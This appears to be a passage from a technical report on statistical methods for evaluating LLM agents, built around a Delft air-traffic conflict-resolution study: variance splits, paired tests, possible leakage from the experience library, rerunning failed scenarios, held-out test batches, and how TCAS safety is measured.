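Treating ten runs of 120 scenarios as 1,200 independent cases makes the standard error too small. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks, each run 20 times, with success probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 runs as independent gave 2.5. More runs per task would have made the wrong figure even smaller, although the test would still have contained only 20 tasks.

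### Measured splits

Published counts are sometimes enough to separate the variance between tasks from the variance between runs of the same task. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a computer-use agent attempted 50 tasks five times each, with a different random seed each time. It fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none. For *c* successes in *m* runs, an unbiased estimate of the within-task variance is *c*(*m* − *c*)/(*m*(*m* − 1)). This is 0.2 for each of the two tasks with mixed results and 0 for the others, so the average is 2 × 0.2/50 = 0.008. The 50 success rates have a variance of 0.107. Subtracting the run-to-run noise in those rates (0.008/5) leaves a between-task variance of 0.106, or 93% of the total variance, so the agent's results were largely consistent from run to run.

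*AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a coding agent on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and varied on the other 16. Each of those 16 has a within-case variance of 0.2 or 0.3, so the average over all 32 is between 0.10 and 0.15, at least 12 times the figure for the computer-use agent. The developers had chosen a mid-range model to expose such variation. Yet the agent's overall quality score, on a scale from 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 over the five runs, which shows that a stable overall score can hide a lot of variation in individual cases.

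Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, report a result between these two. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks, scored from 0 to 1. The variance in scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task, so differences between tasks made up 78% of the total. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them in all five runs.

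The between-task share is also called the *intraclass correlation*. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports shares from 30% to 77% on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, depending on the model and task difficulty. Because the range is so wide, a team testing a collision-avoiding agent would have to measure the share for its own agent and scenarios.

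### Whether to add scenarios or runs

Based on the split measured by Sediqin and colleagues, running each of the 87 tasks once gives a standard error of √(0.183/87) = 4.6 points for the wider population of tasks. Running each task five times reduces it only to 4.2 points, and no number of runs could bring it below 4.1. Using the same 435 runs on 435 different tasks would reduce it to 2.1 points.

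Extra runs reduce the standard error much more if only the fixed set matters, as when the scenarios make up a complete training syllabus, because the between-scenario term then disappears. For the 87 tasks, the standard error falls from 2.1 points with one run each to 1.0 with five. The power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues also applies to a fixed set. They calculate that, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about nine passes with each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

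For the wider population, the best number of runs per scenario depends on cost. If creating a scenario costs *a* times as much as running it once, the most efficient number is about

*m* = √(*a* × within-scenario variance / between-scenario variance)

If an expert has to write each scenario, and writing one costs 25 times as much as a run, variances of 0.040 and 0.143 give *m* = √(25 × 0.28) = 2.6, so two or three runs per scenario would be sensible. The Delft program makes scenarios at almost no cost, so *a* is close to 0 and the best choice is to run as many scenarios as possible once each.

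But a test with one run per scenario can't measure pass^k or identify unstable scenarios. A reasonable compromise is to repeat a sample of the scenarios. With a budget of 1,200 runs, for instance, researchers could run 900 scenarios once and another 30 ten times each. The sample should be random, because repeating only the scenarios the agent failed would bias estimates for the whole set.

Even ten runs give little information about a single scenario. By the formula for zero events, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% in that scenario. Five runs give even less information, since an agent that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of succeeding in all five. Sediqin and colleagues repeated their own measurement and found that labels based on repeated runs can be unreliable. In the first set of runs, the results for 25% of the 87 tasks changed between pass,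 partial credit and fail. In a second set, which used the same configuration and 50 of the same tasks, the results for 46% changed.

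## Comparing agents and reusing the same scenarios

All eight Delft configurations faced the same 120 scenarios, so none could score higher by getting an easier set. But Andriuškevičius and Sun also used these scenarios to choose a sampling temperature and to find weaknesses in their prompts, and they probably filled the experience library from them too. A configuration tuned on these scenarios may do better on them than on new ones.

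### Counting only the scenarios where two agents differ

If two agents both resolve a scenario, or both fail it, the result doesn't help to show which agent is better. *McNemar's exact test* therefore uses only the scenarios that one agent resolved and the other did not. If the agents are equally good, each of these scenarios is as likely to favour one agent as the other, like a coin toss. Let *n* be the number of such scenarios and *k* the smaller of the two agents' shares of them. The *p-value* is the probability that *n* fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly:

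*p* = 2 × (C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k*)) / 2ⁿ

If the formula gives more than 1, *p* is 1. By convention, researchers treat a *p* below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. The test also works for agents whose results vary from run to run, because if two agents have the same chance of success in every scenario, each is equally likely to be the one that succeeds when only one does.

Pairing the results by scenario can make a comparison much more sensitive. Suppose one agent fails 40 of 120 scenarios and another fails 30. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a *p* of about 0.2, which is no real evidence of a difference. But if the second agent's 30 failures are all among the first agent's 40, the results differ in ten scenarios, and the second agent succeeds in all ten. A paired test then gives a *p* of 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

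The Delft study reports only totals, so readers can't tell which scenarios two configurations both failed, but they can still work out the possible values of *p*. The single GPT-4o agent failed eight scenarios without the library and one with it. If that one was among the eight, the split is 7–0 and *p* = 2/128 = 0.016. If it was a different scenario, the split is 8–1 and *p* = 2 × (1 + 9)/512 = 0.039.

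| Comparison | Failures | *p* with most overlap | *p* with no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one agent: without and with library | 8 and 1 | 0.016 | 0.039 |
| GPT-4o: three agents without library, one agent with it | 4 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o without library: one agent and three agents | 8 and 4 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Llama3-70B, one agent: without and with library | 58 and 29 | below 0.001 | 0.003 |

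The library's effect on the single Llama3-70B agent is therefore very unlikely to be chance, and there is some evidence for its effect on the single GPT-4o agent. There is no such evidence for the difference between 116 and 119. If two equally good agents had different results on as many scenarios as these two did, chance would produce a split at least this uneven at least a quarter of the time. A file recording each configuration's result on each scenario would replace each pair of limits with a single value.

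Even the *p* of 0.016 to 0.039 needs caution. Eight configurations make 28 pairs, so one or two would be expected to fall below 0.05 even if all eight were equally good. Counting only the four comparisons that isolate the library is fairer, because the study set out to test the library. A strict correction for four comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.05/4 = 0.0125, which the GPT-4o result narrowly misses.

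The four GPT-4o configurations failed 17 of their 480 runs, or 3.5%. If each had a true failure rate of 3.5%, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one would score 119 or better. The group's best score, 119, may therefore be partly luck.

With very few scenarios, even a large difference can be inconclusive. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares four scaffolds on 15 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. GPT-4o passed between 6 and 10 tasks, depending on the scaffold. Even if the best and worst scaffolds differed on only four tasks, all in favour of the best, *p* would be 0.125. Repeating one combination of model and scaffold changed the result on two of the 15 tasks, so the paper reports the size of the differences without claiming statistical significance.

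All three models in that comparison scored lowest with ReAct, a format in which the model writes its tool calls as ordinary text. Andriuškevičius and Sun had already rejected ReAct while building their agents, partly because a model wrote "60 (monitor for 1 minute)" where a tool needed a plain number. Developers make many such choices before the first scored run, and most never appear in a results table.

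A set of scenarios designed to rank agents should contain many that some agents fail and others resolve. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested this idea on eight benchmarks. Keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% while largely preserving the ranking. Rankings from random subsets were less reliable and varied a lot with the random seed.

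Every GPT-4o configuration resolved all 80 of the Delft set's scenarios with two or three aircraft, so those scenarios did not help compare the configurations. Replacing them with more four-aircraft scenarios would make differences between configurations easier to detect. It would also lower every score, so the new success rate would no longer describe the original mix of traffic.

### The preliminary test with 12 scenarios

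In the preliminary test, each of the 25 combinations of model and temperature ran as a single agent without the library on the same 12 level scenarios. These are the numbers of scenarios resolved:

| Model | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Llama3-70B | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Gemma2-9B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
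| Llama3-8B | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

They dropped the three weaker models and chose a temperature of 0.3 for GPT-4o. It had done just as well at 0, but they expected a little randomness to produce more creative solutions. Llama3-70B at 1.2 had the highest score in the table, so they tried that setting again on the full set, where it resolved 35 of 120 scenarios, compared with 62 at 0.3.

When many agents are compared, the highest score is usually above that agent's true success rate, because the winner tends to have benefited from luck. Suppose 25 configurations all have a true success rate of 70% and their results are independent. On 12 scenarios, there is an 89% chance that the best of them will resolve at least 11, a score above 90%. On 120 scenarios, the best score would typically be only about 78%.

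This can't fully explain the 12 out of 12. At its success rate on the full set, Llama3-70B had about a 1 in 2.6 million chance of a perfect score, and 25 attempts would raise this only to about 1 in 100,000. If all 35 successes were among the level scenarios, the chance would be about 1 in 640. Even then, 25 combinations that good would produce a perfect score only about 4% of the time, and the three weaker models clearly weren't that good.

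The 12 scenarios may have been easier than the level half of the full set. Llama3-70B's other results fit this, since at 0.3 it resolved 83% of the 12 but only around 60% of the level scenarios in the full set. GPT-4o's results don't fit, since it also resolved 83% of the 12 but 93% of the full set, which includes the climbs and descents. Perhaps the 12 happened to suit Llama3-70B.

Something in the setup may also have changed between the two tests, such as a prompt, a tool description or the software on the company's server. Andriuškevičius and Sun don't mention any change, but one could have helped GPT-4o and hurt Llama3-70B. It is also odd that Llama3-70B's score fell slowly from 10 to 8 as the temperature rose to 0.9, then jumped to 12 at the highest setting, where its choice of words was most random.

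The most plausible explanation is probably a mixture of luck and easier scenarios. If Llama3-70B had an 80% chance of success on each of the 12 runs, it would get a perfect score about 7% of the time, which is unremarkable for one of 25 results. Repeating those runs would have been an easy check. Another score near 12 would suggest that the scenarios were easier, and a score of 6 or 7 would suggest luck or a change in the setup.

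In the conference version of the study, Andriuškevičius and Sun say only that a temperature of 0.3 gave the most stable results. They leave out that the best preliminary score did not hold up on a larger set, which is one of the more useful findings in the thesis.

Both temperatures were tried on the full set, so the same 120 scenarios were used to choose Llama3-70B's temperature and to measure its success rate. The resulting bias is probably slight, because there were only two candidates and their results differed by 27 scenarios, a difference with a *p* below 0.01 no matter how many scenarios failed at both temperatures. The bias would be larger if a team tried 20 similar settings on the test set and reported the best.

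### Whether the experience library contained the test scenarios

If the experience library contains a note on the scenario the agent is facing, the agent may be looking up the answer.

The thesis strongly suggests that this could happen. Andriuškevičius and Sun kept only notes written by GPT-4o and left out runs with more than seven commands to keep the notes short. They say this excluded only a few scenarios, because they still had 110 notes "out of a potential 120". The test set also has 120 scenarios, so GPT-4o probably attempted the test scenarios and wrote one note on each.

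The researchers might have used a separate set of 120 practice scenarios, but neither the thesis nor the conference paper describes such a set or a rule to stop the search from returning a note on the current scenario. The 2024 preprint doesn't mention either one, and it doesn't give the number of notes. The published descriptions therefore suggest an overlap but don't prove it.

If the notes did come from the test scenarios, the search could quite easily find the current scenario's own note. Filtering by the number of aircraft and the type of conflict leaves about nine notes, so even a random choice among them would return that note about 10% of the time. Choosing the note with the most similar description could return it much more often.

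The study's precautions wouldn't prevent this. The notes use relative altitudes and leave out the real call signs, but their commands still fit the original scenario exactly. If a note from the same conflict specifies that one aircraft should climb 2,000 feet and another should descend 2,000, it is a complete solution.

In one logged run, Llama3-70B followed a note from the library exactly. Three aircraft were at 29,600 feet, and the note recommended raising one by 1,627 feet and lowering another by 2,370. The agent sent them to 31,227 and 27,230 feet, which resolved the conflict. Llama3-70B had failed the same scenario without the library.

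That note almost certainly came from a different scenario, because it described two of the aircraft as descending and all three here were level. The library worked as intended in this run, at least in the sense that a solution to one conflict also worked for another. But the agent showed little judgement in copying two odd numbers from another situation, one of which was smaller than the 2,000 feet of separation in its instructions.

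The agent had also described the conflict as parallel, with all three aircraft heading the same way, although one was flying towards the other two. If the scenario's own note was filed under another type, this mistake would have kept the search from finding it. In the preprint, Andriuškevičius and Sun mention that Llama3-70B often made a similar mistake, searching for conflicts between two aircraft when it was dealing with four. Such mistakes limit how much of Llama3-70B's improvement can come from looking up the same scenario.

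The results with three agents are also some evidence against simple recall, because the library didn't change the total for either model. The totals would probably have gone up if the planner had often received a working solution to the same scenario. But only four or five failures were left to fix, and the planner's solution still had to pass through two more agents.

The single Llama3-70B agent rose from 62 to 91 with written advice from GPT-4o, a stronger model. Because every note came from GPT-4o, the rise doesn't show that Llama3-70B learned from its own experience. Such advice could be valuable in practice, but it may have been about the same scenarios used in the test.

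Other agent tests have had similar problems. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which runs many agents under the same conditions, excluded one τ-bench agent because leaked data had invalidated its results. The agent was *few-shot*, meaning that its prompt contained worked examples. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, those examples overlapped with the test tasks.

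The project found the leak through an automated analysis of the agents' logs, and the same method could answer the question about the Delft library. Each log records which note the search returned, so a short program could count how often the note came from the scenario the agent was facing. If this was common, the researchers could repeat the runs and block the matching note each time.

Two recent papers design their tests to avoid the problem. One of them, *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), builds the memory from a separate collection of past runs before the agent sees any test task. The memory then stays fixed, and the agent can only read it.

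*EvoWeave* (2026) lets the agent learn during the test. Its memory starts empty, and whatever it stores after one task is available for the next. The agent never receives the correct answers. No task appears twice and separate runs don't share memories, so the agent can't look up a task it has already attempted.

With a fixed memory, the agent gets the same help in every scenario, so the success rate describes a single configuration. If the memory grows during the test, the agent gets no help from it in the first scenario and the most in the 120th, so the success rate is an average over an agent that keeps changing. The order of the scenarios then also affects the result, which is why *EvoWeave* uses the same order for every method it compares.

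Blocking the exact match may not be enough for the Delft set, because the program makes several scenarios of each kind and some are nearly the same. To find out whether the notes help with unfamiliar conflicts, the researchers could leave a whole type out of the library, for example by building it without parallel conflicts and then testing the agent only on parallel ones.

### Changing the prompts and rerunning the failures

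After the main test, Andriuškevičius and Sun read the logs of failed runs, changed the prompts and reran the failed scenarios. They did this for all four GPT-4o configurations and for Llama3-70B with three agents.

| Configuration | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one agent | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, one agent, library | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, three agents | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, three agents, library | 4 | 2 |
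| Llama3-70B, three agents | 5 | 4 |
| Llama3-70B, three agents, library | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 6 |

They had good reasons for the changes, which all address mistakes in the logs:

- The executor's prompt had said nothing about instructions to hold an altitude or heading. It now tells the executor to send a command for these too.
- The planner now says how long the verifier should wait before it writes a new plan.
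- Some agents followed the library too rigidly, in one case sending two conflicting aircraft to the same altitude. A reminder to adapt the solution now stands at the end of each note, where the agent reads it last.
- One agent misread a tool's report of an aircraft's altitude before and after a period of monitoring, so the tool's description now explains which number is current.
- The new prompt encourages the agents to use turns as well as altitude changes, because a turn would also have helped in some parallel conflicts.

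None of these changes refers to a particular scenario, so they could well help with other traffic. Most engineers would have made similar changes. But the team reran only the scenarios that had failed, so it is hard to measure how much the changes helped.

Some failed runs would succeed on a second attempt even if nothing had changed. Some of the failed scenarios are hard for the agent, but in others it was unlucky, and the bad luck usually doesn't repeat. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. If an unchanged agent has a 70% chance of resolving each of its eight failed scenarios, it will resolve 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 of them on average in a rerun, and all eight about 6% of the time.

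The true figure for the Delft agents is unknown, but their results suggest a possible range. The single GPT-4o agent without the library failed only in scenarios with four aircraft, where it resolved 32 of 40 (80%). If all 40 were equally hard, rerunning the eight failures with the old prompts would resolve 6.4 of them on average, and all eight about one time in six. If the agent always fails the same eight, a rerun would resolve none. The new prompts could therefore account for much or little of the drop from eight failures to zero.

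But luck doesn't explain every result in the table. Llama3-70B with three agents and no library resolved only one of its five failed scenarios when they were rerun. It had resolved every conflict between two aircraft and 75 of the other 80 scenarios. If those 80 were equally hard, its chance of resolving at most one of the five would be less than 1 in 10,000, so most of these failures must have had a more lasting cause than bad luck.

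This fits the explanation in the thesis. Andriuškevičius and Sun had traced these five failures to faulty reasoning, which they didn't expect a better prompt to fix. The new prompts may have made the outcomes worse. Before the changes, two of the five scenarios ended in a collision and three in a loss of separation. Afterwards, four ended in a collision, so at least two scenarios went from a loss of separation to a collision, although this too could be chance.

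The reminder in the library notes is the only change that affects just the configurations with the library, and its effect is unclear. Llama3-70B cleared all five failures with the library and only one without it, but GPT-4o with three agents cleared two of four with the library and all four without it.

Rerunning only the failed scenarios also can't detect new failures among the scenarios the agent had passed. The single GPT-4o agent had passed 112, and nobody reran those with the new prompts. If the changes made it fail 2% of them, there would be about two new failures, but the table would still show zero.

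The new waiting rule, for example, could have this effect. The verifier now waits 100 seconds after a change of 4,000 feet, which prevents a needless correction when the plan is good. But if the plan is bad and the aircraft are 113 seconds from losing separation, as in one of the thesis's readouts, only 13 seconds are left to fix it. An earlier check might have found the problem in time.

Rerunning only the failures can make a useless change look effective. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 15 chance of failing each scenario, so it fails about 8 of 120, and the researchers add a sentence to the prompt that has no effect. If they rerun only those eight scenarios, they will see about 0.5 failures on average and might conclude that the change fixed almost everything. If they reran all 120, the agent would fail about eight again.

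According to the thesis's conclusion, GPT-4o resolved its remaining conflicts after further improvements. This is true of the single agent, but it isn't a score of 120 out of 120, because no one configuration produced all those results. To get such a score, the researchers would have to run the new prompts on the whole set.

The team could have separated the effect of the new prompts from luck by also rerunning the 27 failures with the old prompts. This would have taken only 27 extra runs, or 270 with ten runs per scenario. Running both versions on all 120 scenarios would be better still, because McNemar's test could then compare how many scenarios succeeded only with the new prompts and how many succeeded only with the old ones.

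### Tuning on one batch and testing on another

Even a full rerun would have one weakness. The researchers wrote the new prompts after studying failures on the same scenarios, so the prompts might suit those failures better than others. The standard remedy is to test on *held-out scenarios*, which are not used to develop, tune or choose a configuration, or to fill its memory.

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) examines programs that automatically improve an agent's prompts and tools. It uses Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. A program that can try many changes on a fixed list of tasks may find some that raise the score but don't help on other tasks, or even make the agent worse at them.

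The paper tests for this in two phases. The program first improves the agent on one group of tasks, and then new tasks arrive. One such program, GEPA, raised the score in the first phase, but the improvement carried over poorly to the new tasks, which a test of the first phase alone would have missed.

Andriuškevičius and Sun made one round of changes by hand, so their risk of fitting the prompts to the test was much smaller than GEPA's. But the risk grows with each round. An agent that is truly 96% reliable has about a 4.5% chance of scoring 119 or better on 120 scenarios. If a team tries 20 such versions and their results are independent, there is a 60% chance that at least one will score that high.

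The Delft program makes this easy, because it can produce a new batch in seconds from a new *random seed*, the number that determines its random choices. A sound procedure would be:

1. Generate a development batch. Use it to choose the model and temperature, fix the prompts and build the library. The researchers can run it as often as they like.
2. Freeze the whole configuration, including the library, and write it down.
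3. Generate a test batch from new seeds. Before any agent sees it, remove the scenarios that don't end in a collision when nobody acts, and those that no permitted command can resolve.
4. Run the frozen configuration on the test batch and report that result.

If the researchers change a prompt after looking at the failures, the test batch becomes part of the development data, and they need a new batch for the next score. Generating one takes almost no time or money, but running the agents on it still takes both.

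Every configuration in a comparison should run on the same test batch so that the results stay paired. A larger batch would also help with close comparisons such as 116 against 119. With the same failure rates and overlap, 240 scenarios would give an average split of 6–0 (*p* = 0.03) if the higher-scoring configuration's one failure was shared, and 360 would give 12–3 (*p* = 0.04) if it wasn't. So two or three times as many scenarios might be enough, although a real test could easily come out less favourably than these averages.

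The researchers should keep the test seeds private until the runs are finished, then publish them with the program so that other teams can recreate the same scenarios and check the result. The researchers should use new seeds to test a new agent, because by then the old scenarios may be in a model's training data or another team's library.

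## From a success rate to the risk in deployment

Even a score on held-out scenarios covers only situations in which aircraft are about to collide. An agent at work would spend most of its time watching traffic that needs no help, where it could do harm by giving an unnecessary command. Its risk therefore has two parts:

failures per hour = Σ *fᵢpᵢ* + *gh*

Here *fᵢ* is the number of conflicts of type *i* per hour, and *pᵢ* is the chance that the agent fails one. *g* is the number of times per hour that the agent checks traffic with no conflict, and *h* is the chance that it then causes a loss of separation. The Delft set helps to estimate *pᵢ* for the kinds of conflict its program generates, but provides no information about *fᵢ*, *g* or *h*.

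### Harm where no collision was coming

An *unresolved* failure is harm that was coming anyway and that the agent didn't prevent, while an *induced* failure is harm that the agent caused. In an invented example, an agent checks the traffic 100 times an hour and finds one conflict and 99 quiet situations. It fails to resolve 0.83% of conflicts, as the best Delft configuration did, and causes a loss of separation in 0.1% of quiet checks.

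| Situation | Number per hour | Chance of failure | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 1 | 0.83% | 0.008 |
| Quiet check | 99 | 0.1% | 0.099 |

The agent fails about once every nine hours, and it causes twelve failures for every conflict it leaves unresolved. Resolving every conflict would therefore lower total failures by only 8%.

An agent could reach an induced rate of 0.1% without behaving very strangely. For example, it might give an unnecessary command in 2% of quiet checks, with one in 20 of those commands leading to a loss of separation. The two kinds of failure would be equally common at an induced rate of about 1 in 12,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, researchers would need about 36,000 quiet situations with no induced failures.

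Developers who tune their prompts on a set in which every case ends in collision unless the agent acts will not see the harm that unnecessary commands can do. The fixed rule described earlier, which orders climbs and descents without using the aircraft's positions, could resolve most of the level Delft scenarios, but in ordinary traffic it could send an aircraft through the altitude of another one flying 1,000 feet above it.

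A test of quiet traffic should include situations that look dangerous but aren't. *Final report on the safety of ACAS II* (Raynaud and Arino, 2006) describes radar recordings of close encounters at European cruising altitudes. In about two thirds of them, an aircraft was levelling off 1,000 feet above or below another. Conflict software can report these encounters as conflicts even though nobody needs to act. An agent that relies on such reports might turn or climb an aircraft needlessly, perhaps towards a third one.

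### How aviation tests collision avoidance

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend when a collision seems close. It works independently of air traffic control and is most active in the last minute before a possible collision. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews how engineers have designed and tested TCAS and its successor, ACAS X.

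The tests start from an *encounter model*, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built one from nine months of US radar recordings, which covered 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. A program uses the model to sample starting positions, speeds and altitudes, and then each aircraft's turns and climbs step by step. The model captures how these variables are related. For example, aircraft tend to fly faster at higher altitudes.

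Raynaud and Arino define a safety encounter model to include both encounters with a risk of collision and induced failures, where a pilot's response to an alert could create such a risk.

Engineers run the same encounters with and without the system and count *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The *risk ratio* is

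P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

A perfect system has a risk ratio of 0%, and one that leaves the risk unchanged has a ratio of 100%. The ratio is the sum of two parts. The unresolved part comes from near collisions that happen with or without the system, and the induced part comes from those that happen only with it.

Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, ran 500,000 encounters from the US model. When both aircraft had version 7.1, they got these results:

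| Pilots | Risk ratio | Unresolved | Induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow TCAS | 1.59% | 1.28% | 0.31% |
| One ignores it | 9.61% | 5.34% | 4.27% |

In a million encounters without TCAS, about 3,100 would end in a near mid-air collision. If both pilots follow TCAS, about 40 of those collisions remain, and TCAS causes about 10 new ones among the 996,900 encounters that would otherwise have been safe. That is only about one in 100,000 safe encounters, but safe encounters are so common that the new collisions make up a fifth of the total of about 50.

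A set built like the Delft one would contain only the 3,100 dangerous encounters. The risk ratio on that set would equal the agent's failure rate, with no induced part, because every scenario would end badly without the agent's intervention. The best Delft configuration's 0.83% isn't comparable with the 1.28% for TCAS, because the Delft agent usually had more time to act, the study counted any loss of separation as a failure, and the traffic came from a short program instead of radar recordings.

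Aviation researchers also use sets made up entirely of collisions. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) compares four ways of training a network to detect other aircraft, using 1,000 encounters that all end in a near mid-air collision if nobody acts. Such a set can be used to compare how many collisions each network lets happen, but not to measure how often false detections would cause harm in safe traffic.

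Aviation tests also count unnecessary alerts, since too many can distract pilots and make them distrust the system. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, report one test in which two aircraft flew level, exactly 500 feet apart vertically. In 175,184 such encounters, TCAS issued 14,912 alerts telling a pilot to climb or descend, and a version of ACAS X issued 9,919. A similar test for a language-model agent would count the commands it gives when it should do nothing.

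An agent that does a controller's job needs different encounters from those used for TCAS, because a controller acts earlier and has to keep aircraft much farther apart. According to *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019), encounters designed to trigger collision avoidance may be unsuitable for testing a system that should keep aircraft well clear of each other. Drawing encounters from recorded traffic would still work, but someone would have to model what controllers see several minutes before a possible loss of separation.

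### The same system in different traffic

The mix of traffic affects the risk ratio of TCAS just as it affects an agent's success rate. The TCAS study gives risk ratios for version 7.0 when the other aircraft has no TCAS. The ratio is 10.81% if the other aircraft flies level and 16.10% if it doesn't. In the US model, 70% of the other aircraft fly level, so the overall ratio is about

0.70 × 10.81% + 0.30 × 16.10% = 12.4%

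This average is valid if both kinds of encounter are equally dangerous without TCAS. It is close to the study's 12.46%. In the European model, only 35% to 55% of aircraft fly level. Using the midpoint, 45%, instead of 70% gives 13.7%.

Yet the same version of TCAS has a risk ratio of 23.1% in the European model. The share of level aircraft explains only about an eighth of the difference between the two models. Espindle and colleagues list other differences, including more traffic near airports in the European recordings. Reweighting therefore corrects only for the features that researchers have measured, and it works only if the encounters within each group are equally hard in both places.

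The risk per flight hour also depends on how often encounters happen. The US recordings contain 0.0163 encounters per flight hour and the European ones 0.0023. Multiplying these rates by the chance of a near mid-air collision without TCAS, and then by the risk ratio, gives roughly 6.5 near mid-air collisions per million flight hours in the US and 1.5 in Europe. TCAS removes a smaller share of the risk in the European model, but the remaining risk per hour is lower there.

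Sets of deliberately difficult encounters give very different rates. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, TCAS had near mid-air collisions in about 2 of every 10,000 encounters from the US model. In another set, named after a known problem with TCAS reversing its instructions too late, the rate was 4.1%, or 188 times as high. ACAS X did better in both, so either set could show which system was safer, but the 4.1% rate would greatly overstate the risk of an ordinary flight.

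Reweighting the Delft results can also make them look more precise than they are. The best configuration failed one of the 40 scenarios with four aircraft and none of the others. Katz and colleagues note that most encounters involve only two aircraft. Suppose 99% of conflicts have two aircraft and 1% have four. The estimated failure rate is then 0.01 × 2.5% = 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000, which is 33 times lower than the unweighted rate of 0.83%. But the evidence for the new estimate is weaker, because 99% of its weight is on the two-aircraft scenarios, which are only a third of the set. Zero failures in those 40 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 7.2%.

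### How many cases a safety target requires

By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent cases without a failure. It takes about 3,000 for 0.1% and 3 million for one in a million. If one case fails, the number needed rises by more than half, to about 4.7 million for one in a million.

Aviation safety targets are usually rates per flight hour, so they need converting before anyone can compare them with a test. At cruising altitudes where aircraft may fly 1,000 feet apart, the International Civil Aviation Organization's target for vertical collision risk is at most 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. Suppose the agent in the invented example controls 20 aircraft at a time. Each hour of its work is then 20 flight hours, so the target allows

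20 × 5 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour of the agent's work

The agent faces one conflict an hour. If every failure caused an accident, it could fail at most one conflict in 10 million, even if it never caused harm in quiet traffic. Showing that it meets this limit would take about 30 million conflicts without a failure, 250,000 times as many as the Delft set contains.

Most losses of separation don't end in an accident, because the aircraft miss each other by chance or TCAS helps the pilots avoid a collision. If one failure in 1,000 caused an accident, the target would allow 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. The agent could then fail one conflict in 10,000, and showing that it met this limit would take about 30,000 cases without a failure. For the 99 quiet checks, the limit would be about one induced failure in a million, which would take 3 million clean cases. Each limit alone uses up the whole allowance,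 so both would have to be lower in practice. The agent in the example has 0.107 failures per hour, about a thousand times the allowed rate.

The result depends heavily on the assumed figure of 1 in 1,000, which would need separate evidence from the same traffic and with the same backup systems.

Jet airliners' actual record is better than this target, at about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours according to Katz and colleagues. Showing from flights alone that a new system was at least that safe would take about 1.95 billion flight hours without a collision. The world's jet airliners fly about 75 million hours a year, so together they would need 26 years to fly that many.

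*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that no practical amount of testing can measure the extremely low failure rates that such software needs. Running several independently written versions doesn't solve the problem, because the versions may fail on the same inputs, and showing that they rarely do so takes just as much testing.

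Kalra and Paddock applied similar arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is no higher takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

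Butler and Finelli's point about several versions also applies to an agent with TCAS behind it. Multiplying the agent's failure rate by that of TCAS gives the combined failure rate only if the failures are independent, and the agent's commands could make them dependent. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. Pilots must now give TCAS priority, but an agent that keeps sending commands during an alert could still confuse them.

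### Making rare failures common in a test

Researchers can cut the number of cases by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and then correcting for this. The method, called *importance sampling*, gives each simulated encounter a weight:

weight = probability in real traffic / probability in the test

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed encounters, divided by the number of encounters in the test.

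Suppose one encounter in 1,000 would end in a near mid-air collision if nobody acted, and an agent fails in 1% of these dangerous encounters. Ordinary sampling would take about 5 million encounters to produce 50 failures. If half the encounters in the test are dangerous, 10,000 are enough. Dangerous encounters are then 500 times as common as in real traffic, so each gets a weight of 0.002. The estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate of 1% of 1 in 1,000.

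Espindle and colleagues used this method for TCAS. In 95% of their sampled encounters, the planned horizontal miss distance was under 500 feet. They estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 0.003 from both 500,000 weighted encounters and a million ordinary ones, but the weighted estimate converged after a fraction of the samples.

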